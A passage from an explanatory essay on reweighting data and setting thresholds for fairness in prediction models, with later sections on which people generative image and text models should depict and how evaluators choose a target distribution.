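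Kamiran and Calders describe several situations in which a developer might want such weights. In one, interviewers at hospitals in different areas survey patients using vague items, such as whether the patient is anxious. The interviewer in Eindhoven records anxiety more readily than the others. A developer who equalises the rates assumes that the interviewers differ and the patients do not. Sending a second interviewer to Eindhoven would test that assumption, so this is an attempt at accuracy correction. In another, a bank finds that ethnicity predicts repayment because people in some groups can more often rely on relatives for help. The bank's records are correct, and using ethnicity would make its predictions more accurate, but Kamiran and Calders reject this on ethical and legal grounds. Equal repayment rates are then a normative target, although the formula for the weights is the same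 in both cases.

### More missed cases in a small group

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the effect of these weights when the groups' rates really differ. They simulated populations of 10,000 people with accurate labels. A condition affected 10% of one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the other, which made up either 20% or 50% of the population. They ran each of the six combinations 3,000 times and trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without the weights.

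The weights did the most harm when the group with the higher rate was also the smaller one. Logistic regression missed 30.7% of that group's cases without weights and 36.8% with them, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. Across the six kinds of model, the increase ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. When the higher-rate group was the majority, its miss rate under logistic regression rose by only 2 points.

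The weighted model looked fairer by the usual measures. The gap between the two groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the small group. The decision tree had almost no gap before weighting, and the weights created one of 4.3 points. The weights did help small groups with a lower rate, reducing such a group's miss rate by 11.2 points with logistic regression.

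Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every model and every combination because new mistakes nearly offset the avoided ones. For every 10,000 members of the small, higher-rate group, the weighted logistic regression flagged 154 fewer people, which added 82 missed cases and removed 72 false alarms. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see almost no change, though a missed illness may be much worse than a false alarm.

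Ionescu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for logistic regression that takes group membership as an input. The weights shift the logarithm of every member's odds by

log(odds in the whole population) − log(odds in the group)

In the clinic, the odds of illness are about 0.15 in the population, 0.25 in B and 0.11 in A. The weights therefore multiply the predicted odds by about 0.6 in B and 1.34 in A. A patient with a true risk of 50% would receive a prediction of 37% in B and 57% in A. Predictions move further in B because it is the smaller group, so the population's rate is closer to A's. The formula assumes a large sample and a correctly specified model that receives each patient's group as an input. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may differ when a model has to infer the group from other features.

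The same weights can improve predictions if the data understate a group's rate. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression in the United States, where doctors are less likely to screen or treat women from ethnic minorities. If these women's true rate is higher and the records are accurate, the weights will make the model miss some of their cases. If the records omit so many cases that these women's rate looks lower than average, the weights will raise their predicted risk and may correct part of the error.

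Even then, the correction is rough. Suppose 12% of B were ill but the clinic had recorded only 6.4%, while A's recorded rate of 10% was correct. The weights would move both groups to 8.9%, which is closer to B's true rate but further from A's.

### A weight on an outcome moves the threshold

Most software turns a predicted probability into a decision by flagging anyone above 50%. Suppose the clinic counts each ill patient nine times in training. If 100 of 1,000 patients with identical records are ill, the weighted data contain 900 ill and 900 healthy patients, so the model predicts a 50% probability of illness for a patient whose true risk is 10%. It will therefore flag everyone whose true risk is above 10%.

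More generally, counting ill patients k times multiplies the odds of illness by k. A patient with a true risk of p then passes the 50% mark when

k × p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a general rule for converting one threshold into another by changing the proportions of the training data. The rule adjusts the negative examples, so a developer who wanted a 10% threshold would give each healthy patient a weight of 1/9. This has the same effect as giving each sick patient a weight of 9, because only the ratio between the weights matters.

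Weighing the harms of the two errors gives the same threshold. If missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, and p is the probability that the patient is ill, treatment has the lower expected harm when 9p > 1 − p, which means when p is above 10%. According to *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022), doctors who treat everyone above a 10% risk accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

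Kamiran and Calders's weights can also be described as setting a different risk threshold for each group. In the clinic, multiplying A's odds by 1.34 and B's by 0.6 leads to the same decisions as leaving the probabilities alone and flagging members of A above a 43% risk and members of B above 63%.

### One weight with several meanings

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for weighting data that differ from the target population when the two kinds of mistake also have different costs. The weight for each outcome is its population ratio multiplied by its cost. Many combinations of ratio and cost give the same product, so the final weight doesn't show which combination its author intended. In each row of this table, the illness rate in the files is 10%, and an ill patient gets nine times the weight of a healthy one.

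| What the developer believes | Illness rate in the target | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files omit most ill people | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| Missed illness is dangerous | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Both, to a lesser degree | 25% | 3 | 9 |

A survey could refute the first row, but it would be irrelevant to the cost in the second. A developer who chose the weight because missed illness is dangerous doesn't think half of the population is ill, or ought to be. The implied target of 50% is only a by-product of writing a cost as a weight. Such a weight expresses a value without adopting a normative target. A model trained with it can lead to good decisions in the real population even though the model's probabilities are wrong there.

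Weights on groups have the same ambiguity. When the census puts B at 20% of the population, the correct weights are 0.89 for A and 2 for B, a ratio of 2.25. The board's weights of 0.78 and 3 have a ratio of about 3.86, which is 1.7 times as large, so the board in effect treats a mistake about a member of B as 1.7 times as bad as the same mistake about a member of A. Someone who saw the weights but not the census figure could not separate the board's priorities from its estimate of B's size.

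### Balancing rare outcomes

Developers often weight or copy examples of a rare outcome until it makes up half of the training data, because a model can otherwise score well by never predicting it. If only 1% of people are ill, for example, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate.

Lombardo and colleagues argue that the problem is treating all mistakes as equally bad, not the rarity of the outcome. In their example, 20 of 100 cases are positive, and missing one is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A model that flags nobody is 80% accurate, but its weighted error is 20 × 9 = 180. Another model finds 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms, so it is only 65% accurate, but its weighted error is 5 × 9 + 30 = 75. If both mistakes were equally bad, the model that flags nobody would be better.

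Balancing the data sets the cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm, to the number of negatives per positive. In the clinic's population, this ratio is 87 to 13, so balancing treats a missed illness as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. For an illness that affects 1% of people, a missed case would count as 99 times as bad. A rare rash would therefore get a much higher weight than a common cancer. Lombardo and colleagues show that balancing minimises the total cost only if the true cost ratio equals the ratio of negatives to positives.

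Balancing the data also distorts the probabilities. A patient whose true risk is 5% would appear to have a risk of 26%, and one whose true risk is 30% would appear to have a risk of 74%. Balancing affects decisions in the same way as lowering the threshold from 50% to the base rate of 13%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. They trained models on the original data and on data balanced by discarding benign cases, copying malignant ones or creating artificial malignant ones. All the models ranked a malignant case above a benign one about 80% of the time. But the balanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5, close to the factor of four expected from the arithmetic. After counting the harm of unnecessary referrals, using the balanced models to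 refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have been worse than referring nobody.

At a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced models found only about 30% of the cancers. Results like this lead developers to balance their data. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, raised the detection rate to about 70% to 75%, about as much as balancing did.

The same happens with more complex models. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with models that included boosted trees and neural networks. The outcomes ranged in frequency from 1.85% (low blood sugar in intensive care) to 35% (diabetes in one group of women). Balancing did not improve how well the models ranked patients, and it raised the average squared error of their probabilities by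 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

Findings on ranking are not unanimous. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) cites a study in which balancing seemed to improve ranking for some algorithms, though it often led to overstated risks. Balancing can also help with particular training methods. Elkan notes that when an outcome is rare, a standard way of simplifying decision trees often reduces the tree to a single rule that assigns everyone to the common class. For neural networks, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that weights speed up learning about rare classes early in training.

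A developer who balances data for such a reason can try to undo the effect afterwards. If training multiplied the odds by k, dividing the predicted odds by k should restore them. Elkan gives the equivalent formula for any change of base rate, assuming that the mix of features stays the same among ill people and among healthy people. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, a similar adjustment corrected the average predicted risk. But it does not fix predictions that are too extreme, another problem that copied and artificial cases can cause. Andersen and colleagues cite other simulations in which standard adjustments left some of the error.

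### Equal weights and worst-group training

Developers also use weights to balance groups. If the clinic gives A and B equal total weight, each member of B counts 2.3 times as much as each member of A, relative to their numbers in the population. A model that must predict one probability for everyone would then learn 15% instead of 13%. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's weights, these weights leave the illness rate within each group unchanged.

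In worst-group training, the developer repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the highest average loss during training, aiming for the model whose worst group does as well as possible. The formula from Stromberg and colleagues that gave a rare class a weight of 7 instead of 4 has the same aim for classes.

The weights from worst-group training depend on how hard each group's outcomes are to predict, as well as on how well the model serves the group. Suppose the clinic wants one probability for everyone and measures loss by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The best prediction for B is 20%, but even then the average loss is higher in B (0.16) than in A (0.10). Worst-group training therefore puts all the weight on B, and the model predicts twice the true risk for members of A. If the clinic instead compared each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable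 for that group, it would choose 15%, the same as with equal weights.

A developer may have a factual reason for worst-group training. The average error in any mix of A and B is at most the error in the worse of the two, so the method limits the average error when nobody knows which mix the model will be used on. If a census then established the mix, the developer could return to population weights. Another developer may use the method because they believe that the group a model serves worst has the strongest moral claim to improvement, and the census would give them no reason to change the weights.

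Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use uncertainty about the mix of groups to define fairness. They vary the groups' sizes while keeping everything within each group the same. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. They prove that the overall rate stays constant exactly when the model meets demographic parity.

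Such stability can be desirable when the model is used to hand out something that both groups should receive equally. But if B grew from 30% to 50% of the clinic's population, the true illness rate would rise from 13% to 15%, and a model whose predictions didn't change would miss the increase.

### When equal rates might be a good goal

Anyone who defends demographic parity on moral grounds has to explain why two groups should receive positive predictions equally often even when their recorded outcomes differ. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) start from Friedler and colleagues' distinction between people's real abilities and measurements of them. They add an earlier stage, the potential that people are born with. They use "life's bias" to mean whatever causes groups with the same potential to develop different abilities, such as unequal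 schools or being unable to afford an unpaid internship.

On this view, correcting a faulty test and correcting for a bad school have the same justification. People are not responsible for errors in how others measure them or for the circumstances in which they grew up. If it is unfair to lose opportunities because of one, it seems unfair to lose them because of the other.

However, not all of life's bias is unjust. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and affects the children's abilities. Others think any inequality that people are not responsible for is unjust if institutions could prevent it. Hertweck and colleagues therefore propose a narrower rule, under which demographic parity is right if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's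 bias is unjust. Applying the rule requires a theory of justice as well as facts.

They then use two invented cases to argue that even this rule is wrong. In one, discrimination has forced the mothers of one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies more often have a painful disorder that shortens life. A therapy during pregnancy prevents it but causes migraines about once a month. A test predicts the disorder perfectly. The groups have equal potential and the inequality is clearly unjust, so the rule requires equal rates of treatment. But doctors could equalise the rates only by withholding the therapy from a child who needs it or giving migraines to a child who doesn't. Every child is better off with the accurate prediction, so no one has a complaint against it.

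In the other case, rescuers send drones to a flooded city and its suburbs. A drone saves more people in the crowded city, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved gives city residents ten times the chance of rescue. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because people have a mild and innocent preference for living near others like them. Although no injustice led to this pattern, Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances of rescue, because everyone equally needs and deserves to be saved. They accept that this case is less decisive, since fewer people would be saved if the chances were equal, and they favour a compromise between equalising chances and saving the most lives.

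The disorder case is strong evidence against any rule based only on the origins of an inequality. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the case isn't unusual just because the therapy harms people who don't need it, since many benefits can harm some recipients, such as a place at a university that is too demanding for the student. They suggest asking how predictions affect the people who receive them.

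The clinic's model is more like the test for the disorder. If bad housing makes B ill more often, the difference is unjust, but hiding it from the model would leave more ill members of B without treatment. Equal rates are easier to defend when everyone wants what the model allocates and the groups have an equal claim to it. Ionescu and colleagues similarly consider the weights suitable when recommendations ought to be equal and there is evidence that one group receives too many and the other too few.

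Even a good argument for equal treatment doesn't require altering the data. The rescuers can send more drones to the suburbs and still estimate correctly how many people each drone will save. Kamiran and Calders mention a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers may not charge women less than men, despite evidence that male drivers have more accidents. An insurer can charge both sexes the same price and still use each sex's true accident rate to forecast its claims.

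### Setting thresholds in the open

Elkan recommends training a model on the data as given and using its probabilities to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. If the data are unrepresentative, as the clinic's are, the developer can first weight them to match the population. Population ratios then affect the probabilities and costs affect only the decision threshold, so people can dispute each separately.

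Patients, doctors and health systems that weigh treatments differently can all use the same probabilities with their own thresholds, and nobody needs to retrain the model when costs change. Costs can also vary from case to case. In an example of Elkan's, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 in goodwill if it refuses an honest one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraud and 2% of the amount by approving an honest payment. It should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15% but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, and no single weight on fraud would produce both thresholds.

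Thresholds also make a policy easier to judge. A clinic that adopted Kamiran and Calders's weights to help B might not notice that they lower B's predicted risks. If the clinic had to announce that members of B needed a 63% risk to qualify for treatment and members of A only 43%, the problem would be obvious. A board that wants to favour B could instead set thresholds of 8% for B and 12% for A, and explain why.

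Kamiran and Calders object to separate thresholds for each group because the decision-maker must then use each person's group membership. They call this contradictory when the goal is for decisions not to depend on the group, and they warn that organisations may be legally accountable for it. Their own method uses group membership only in training, but they accept that their methods can only try to approach the accuracy of separate thresholds. A model that doesn't use group membership can still treat groups differently. When they removed sex from a US income dataset, a decision tree's gap in positive predictions between men and women went from 16.5 points to 16.7, because other features revealed the same information.

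Another objection is that some models are too simple to describe everyone well. Like the straight line fitted to risk by age, such a model must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A developer who cares most about patients near a 10% risk may get a better model by weighting the data to improve its fit there. Moving the threshold afterwards changes how people use the predictions but not which patients the model describes well. Some models also produce poor probabilities whatever the weights. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, whose estimates are usually too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding their threshold by experiment.

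A threshold can miss people it should flag if the model's probabilities are wrong. If the clinic's doctors overlook half of the illness in B, the model will learn a risk of 5% for members of B whose true risk is 10%, and a 10% threshold will miss them. The clinic could flag the right people by lowering B's threshold to 5%. But the threshold would then be as ambiguous as a weight, because an outsider couldn't tell whether the clinic distrusted its records or gave B's health more importance.

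## Which people a generative model should depict

When a generative model writes a story about a doctor or draws one, the doctor is invented, so there is no true sex or race for the model to get wrong. A model that predicts illness, by contrast, can be right or wrong about each patient.

Most fairness measures don't apply to a generative model. Equal opportunity, for example, applies only to real people with real outcomes. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 such measures and finds that none determines which mix of invented people a model should produce. An evaluator can assess the mix only across many outputs. If 100 requests for a picture of a doctor produce 100 white men, the evaluator still needs a target distribution to say how far that mix is from what it should be.

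### Captions and texts as records of the world

Having a model match its training data doesn't spare a developer from choosing a target, because how often people write about something differs from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* examines this mismatch, called reporting bias, because much research on extracting knowledge from text had assumed that it didn't exist. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because everyone knows that people breathe.

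Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, take that example from earlier research and show that captions have the same problem. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. They explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. They searched several caption collections for relevant keywords and checked samples of the matches by hand. In LAION-2B, a web collection widely used to train image models, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions describe where objects are relative to each other and 1.7% give a count.

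Open models scored an average of 54 points below people on tests of such skills. Larger collections did not solve the problem, because the people who write the extra captions have the same habits. Asking annotators for the missing information worked better. With more detailed instructions, they described counts and positions two to three times as often for the same images.

The same habits can distort a count of people. Suppose 33% of chief executives are women, and captions state the sex of 20% of the women but only 2% of the men, because writers treat a male executive as unremarkable. Among the executives whose sex is stated, 83% would be women. The odds that an executive is a woman would then be ten times too high, and no one could tell that from the captions alone, just as no one could tell from the clinic's files how much less often ill people entered them. *On the Value of Cross-Modal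 Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) includes a similar caution about its own counts of words in captions, which may reflect how common things are, which words people use for them or how people write captions.

The pictures are also a skewed sample. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match place names in English captions to countries, for 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share was strongly correlated with its GDP (0.82). For the subjects that could be compared with real-world figures, an average of 33.8% of countries had too few images. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. The method works only on captions that name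 a place, so reporting bias may affect these figures too.

A model that perfectly matched its training data would reproduce the habits of the people who took, posted and captioned the pictures. To make the data match the world by reweighting it, a developer would need to know how likely each kind of person is to be photographed, posted and described, which a census doesn't measure.

### Undoing the effect of a filter

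In 2022, OpenAI described a narrower correction for which it had all the data it needed. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant removing many acceptable ones. They removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images were acceptable.

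To test the filters, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. Asked for "a ceo", the first drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which suggests that the filters affected women more. That difference would turn an even split into about 48% women, so it can't fully explain the pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed a larger share of the women shown as chief executives, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance.

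OpenAI then weighted the remaining images to resemble the original collection. To avoid choosing categories by hand, it trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections. For each image, the classifier estimated the probability that it came from the unfiltered one. The weight was

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from each collection, this ratio estimates the importance weight, with the unfiltered collection as the target distribution.

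The classifier had to be fairly crude. Every image that survived the filters is in both collections, so a classifier that had learned the filters' exact rule would give all these images the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple classifier that recognised only broad categories, so a surviving image could count for more when the filters had removed many others like it.

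After weighting, one of the two words appeared 1% less often than in the original collection, and the other appeared 1% more often. OpenAI also used the weights to train its filtered model further. The model's pictures then became much more like the unfiltered model's on prompts where filtering had increased the bias.

This was an accuracy correction, but the target was OpenAI's original collection rather than a population of people. Suppose 20% of the chief executives in that collection were women and filtering reduced this to 15%. Successful weights would return the share to 20%, even if women held 33% of such jobs or someone thought half the pictures should show women. OpenAI acknowledged this, describing biases in the original collection as a difficult problem outside the scope of the work. The weights also didn't restore the violent and sexual images that had been filtered out.

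For DALL·E 3, OpenAI replaced some broad filters with narrower ones, partly to keep more images of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, by default, the model tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI responded by changing prompts instead of training data. When a prompt left people's characteristics open, ChatGPT rewrote it to describe a more varied group. OpenAI called this a conscious choice and acknowledged that the resulting mix might not match the population of any particular region, so its target was openly normative.

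### The missing target

Zheng and colleagues asked six language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would be 50.0%. Every model exceeded all three figures, but the size of the error depends on the standard. The lowest result was 44 percentage points too high if the standard is the share of actual chief executives, and 27 if it is the share of residents or an equal split. An evaluator might also decide that no particular share is required.

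Zheng and colleagues call the lack of an agreed standard the missing-target problem, and they distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A reference is a record of a population's makeup, such as the official figure of 33.0%. A comparator is any distribution an evaluator measures outputs against. A target is a comparator the evaluator adopts as the standard for a stated use. An evaluator can therefore report how much the executives a model depicts differ from the workforce without claiming that the model ought to match it.

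In their view, turning a reference into a target takes four commitments.

| Commitment | What the evaluator must decide | Zheng and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Object and use | What to count, and for what purpose | Invented main characters, to see who appears in a role in present-day society |
| Admissible population | Whose representation matters, and why | Residents of the country named in the prompt |
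| Allocation | How much weight each member of that population gets | The same weight for every person |
| Measurement | Which categories and sources to use | Population figures, mostly in each country's own categories |

An evaluator needs a defensible choice at each of these steps to have a target. Even then, a large gap between a model's outputs and the target shows that the model is unfair only if unfairness consists in distance from the right target and the measured gap is a good enough estimate of that distance.

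The allocation step hardly matters for sex, because weighting each person equally gives 49.8% women and weighting each category equally gives 50%. It matters much more for race. The US census figures used here have eight racial and ethnic categories, so equal shares would give each 12.5%. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who are 0.19% of residents, would appear at about 66 times their share of the population. The result also depends on how officials draw the categories, because splitting one category in two would raise its people's combined share from 12.5% to about 22%.

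Zheng and colleagues don't oppose depicting marginalised groups at more than their share of the population, but they point out that "increase minority visibility" isn't yet a target, because it doesn't specify which groups should appear more often, by how much, why, or which others should appear less. The clinic's board, by contrast, set a specific target when it chose 30% for B. A group's size also doesn't determine whether it has a claim to more visibility, since a small group may face no disadvantage and a large one may face a great deal.

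### Residents or job holders

Zheng and colleagues choose residents over job holders because they think "in the United States" identifies the society whose members should be able to appear, while "CEO" describes the character's job. Current CEOs reached the job through education, hiring and promotion, and discrimination may have affected each stage. Even accurate workforce statistics don't show that fiction should copy the outcome, and a story can describe an executive's work faithfully whoever the executive is. Zheng and colleagues accept workforce shares as a target when the stated aim is to reproduce the workforce, as in a simulation or a historical reconstruction.

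A defender of workforce shares could point out that the prompt gives both a country and a job, and that anyone guessing the sex of a real US chief executive would use both. Ignoring the job therefore looks arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues can answer that the model isn't guessing about a real person. But the same answer applies to the country, since an invented executive doesn't have to resemble US residents either. Zheng and colleagues concede that the phrase "in the United States" doesn't settle the matter, and present their reading as a premise that others may reject.

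Zheng and colleagues also cannot rule out workforce shares merely because history produced them. As they acknowledge, who lives in a country is also a product of history, through borders, migration and citizenship rules. Their argument therefore depends on the moral claim that members of a society have an interest in being imaginable in its roles, and that the people who now hold a job have no special claim to be the model for pictures of it. This claim is plausible for a children's story about a company, but less so for pictures illustrating an article on who runs large firms.

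The defender could add that people learn from pictures. If half of all generated chief executives were women, some viewers might conclude that women already hold half of these jobs. But this argument needs evidence that viewers treat generated pictures as information about the workforce, and Zheng and colleagues didn't study whether they do. On the other hand, viewers who see few women in a job might conclude that women are unsuited to it.

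Using resident shares for every role has a further problem. US residents include children, but a model should depict chief executives as adults. About 64% of US residents are Christian, but a generated rabbi should be Jewish. Zheng and colleagues could reply that the prompt doesn't leave age or religion open in these cases, because the role already fixes it. Someone must then decide which characteristics are part of a role and which are only common among the people who hold it. That is easy for a rabbi's religion and fairly easy for a chief executive's sex, but people may disagree about, for example, the sex of a combat soldier.

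The argument for residents therefore works for a particular use, but it doesn't establish a default for every prompt that names a job and a place. The 49.8% figure is a fact about residents, but applying it to chief executives makes it a normative target, because new evidence about who holds the job would give the evaluator no reason to change it. The 33.0% figure can serve as a factual target when the task is to depict the workforce as it is. For other tasks, choosing it is also a judgement about what fiction should look like.

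### How much the comparator changes the result

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to measure how much these choices matter. It contains 51,840 outputs from the six models, covering 12 countries or regions and six jobs, from cleaner to chief executive. The main results concern race, religion and sexual orientation. The researchers compare the outputs with a target using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

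Measured against resident shares, the models scored between 0.508 and 0.606, where a higher score means a worse match. A model that matched the targets exactly would have scored no more than about 0.033 by chance. The models also matched equal shares of each category poorly, scoring between 0.462 and 0.558.

These averages understate how much the choice of comparator matters, because switching from residents to equal categories raised some scores and lowered others. The score for a single combination of country, job, type of text and characteristic changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. Zheng and colleagues also set three illustrative limits for how close a result had to be to count as a match. After weighting, switching the comparator changed whether the result counted as a match for 12.8% to 40.0% of the combinations, depending on the model and the limit.

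A separate check compared the mix of men and women in the models' stories set in the United States with both the country's population and the workforce in each job. On average, the mix was slightly further from the workforce than from the population. But this varied by job, so the same model could look better or worse depending on which jobs the evaluator tested. Making every nurse a woman, for example, puts the mix close to the nursing workforce and far from the population, whereas doing the same for engineers puts it further from the workforce than from the population.

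The main scores come from prompts that instructed the models to state each character's sex, race, religion and sexual orientation. Without that instruction, the models seldom mentioned any of these traits except sex. The instruction itself may have changed the characters. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.93 on sexual orientation, which is possible only if very few of its characters were straight, because straight people are at least 94% of each target population. Reporting bias could be part of the explanation, though AP-Bench doesn't test this. If writers mostly mention a character's orientation when the character isn't straight, a model told to mention it may produce characters who aren't straight.

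All the main prompts were in English, and the language of a prompt can affect the results. In a preliminary test of a different model, 68.4% of the characters were women with English prompts and 43.2% with Chinese prompts.

### Questions of fact, value and association

The request for a chief executive doesn't specify whether the characters should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call a test that leaves this unspecified a correlation benchmark. Another example compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". The paper distinguishes such tests from descriptive benchmarks, which test knowledge of facts, and normative benchmarks, which test judgements based on stated values.

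Two of their own tests show the difference between a question of accuracy and a question of values. The first is whether a racial group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020, which can be checked against employment records. The second is whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation. The same records are relevant, but answering this question also requires a view about what representation is for.

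Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating every group the same. Only three had a clear aim and required the model to distinguish between groups. A developer who relied on the others could teach a model to ignore differences that matter. For example, US law makes men but not women subject to the military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong.

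They therefore wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. They tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make the models worse at recognising real differences. The descriptive questions give firmer evidence because critics can check the answers. A low score on the normative questions may mean only that a model's answers reflect different values from those used to write the answer key.

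Wang and colleagues open with the best-known case of a model failing to reflect a relevant difference, the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini generated in 2024. A request for a picture of Nazis leaves much less room for choice about race than a request for a chief executive, because it names a historical group whose members were overwhelmingly white. The images seem to result from applying a racial diversity target to a prompt that had already settled the group's racial makeup. For such a prompt, we can judge a single picture wrong without first deciding whether images should reflect residents or job holders.

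It is difficult to recognise which prompts leave people's characteristics unspecified. OpenAI meant ChatGPT to add descriptions only to vague prompts for DALL·E 3, but early versions sometimes changed details the user had given or added people to scenes that had none.

In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for models' low scores on the normative questions. They suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but tend to replace a hard judgement with a simple rule of equal treatment. They had models first decide whether a situation justified treating groups differently, and then answer the question. In 28 of 40 comparisons, across ten models and four sets of questions, this method gave the best score for recognising differences, even though one rival method gave the models worked examples from the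 same test.

They also looked for a mechanism inside some of the models and found artificial neurons whose activity changed when a prompt called for equal treatment or for recognising differences. Switching off the neurons linked to differences reduced correct answers on the matching questions by an average of 17%, and switching off those linked to equality reduced them by 35%. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced correct answers much less.

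This supports the view that the models have some ability they don't use by default. But giving a model the correct answer to the first step didn't always improve its final answer, so the use of equal treatment as a shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also left out the descriptive questions, because a model might fail those simply because it lacks the relevant knowledge. So their results don't show that the two-step method would prevent historical errors such as Gemini's.

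### Letting users set the target

If reasonable people want different targets, a developer could let users choose. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that does this for image generators. The user can ask for equal shares for each group, the shares found in a country or the world, or some other distribution. If the choice requires statistics, a language model looks them up and records its sources and its confidence in them. The system then divides the images among more specific prompts. In one example, the figures for doctors are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, so a set of 50 images would include about 28 from a prompt for a White doctor and 3 from a prompt for a Black doctor.

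Nizam and Davis tested the system on 30 occupations, using a six-point scale of skin tone. Without it, one image generator gave the two darkest tones to fewer than 2% of people in high-status jobs and more than 48% of people in low-status jobs. When the target was equal shares, the figure for high-status jobs rose to 30%. To measure error, they grouped the tones into light, medium and dark, squared the difference between each group's actual and target share, and added the squares. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030, and it also fell in tests with three other image generators.

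Two earlier methods for increasing diversity did worse than the unmodified generator, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335, because they produced far too many people with dark skin. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions. Caption writers seldom mention that a doctor has light skin but more often mention dark skin, so prompting for dark skin changes the generator's output much more than prompting for light skin does. This is another effect of reporting bias, and adding a word to a prompt can therefore overshoot the target. Their system limits the problem by fixing the number of images for each group in advance.

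The results are strongest for targets expressed in skin tones. Workforce statistics usually record race or ethnicity, which neither people nor software can reliably identify from a picture, so Nizam and Davis couldn't check whether the images matched those targets. The language model may also retrieve wrong figures, and a prompt that mentions race may also change a person's clothes or surroundings. A user who wanted to exclude a group could set its share to zero.

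Giving users a choice doesn't remove the need for a default. When the system finds no reliable statistics, it gives each of the six skin tones an equal share. This is the equal-category rule, so its results would change if the scale divided skin tones differently, though Nizam and Davis call it demographically neutral. They use equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime" because they think arrest statistics reflect policing and so make a poor target. Yet in their experiments the system used workforce statistics for occupations when it could find them, and Zheng and colleagues similarly object that those statistics reflect how people were hired and promoted. Someone who asks for a single picture of a doctor may not think to set a distribution, in which case the developer's default will determine how likely each kind of doctor is to appear.

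## The legal dispute over altering accurate outputs

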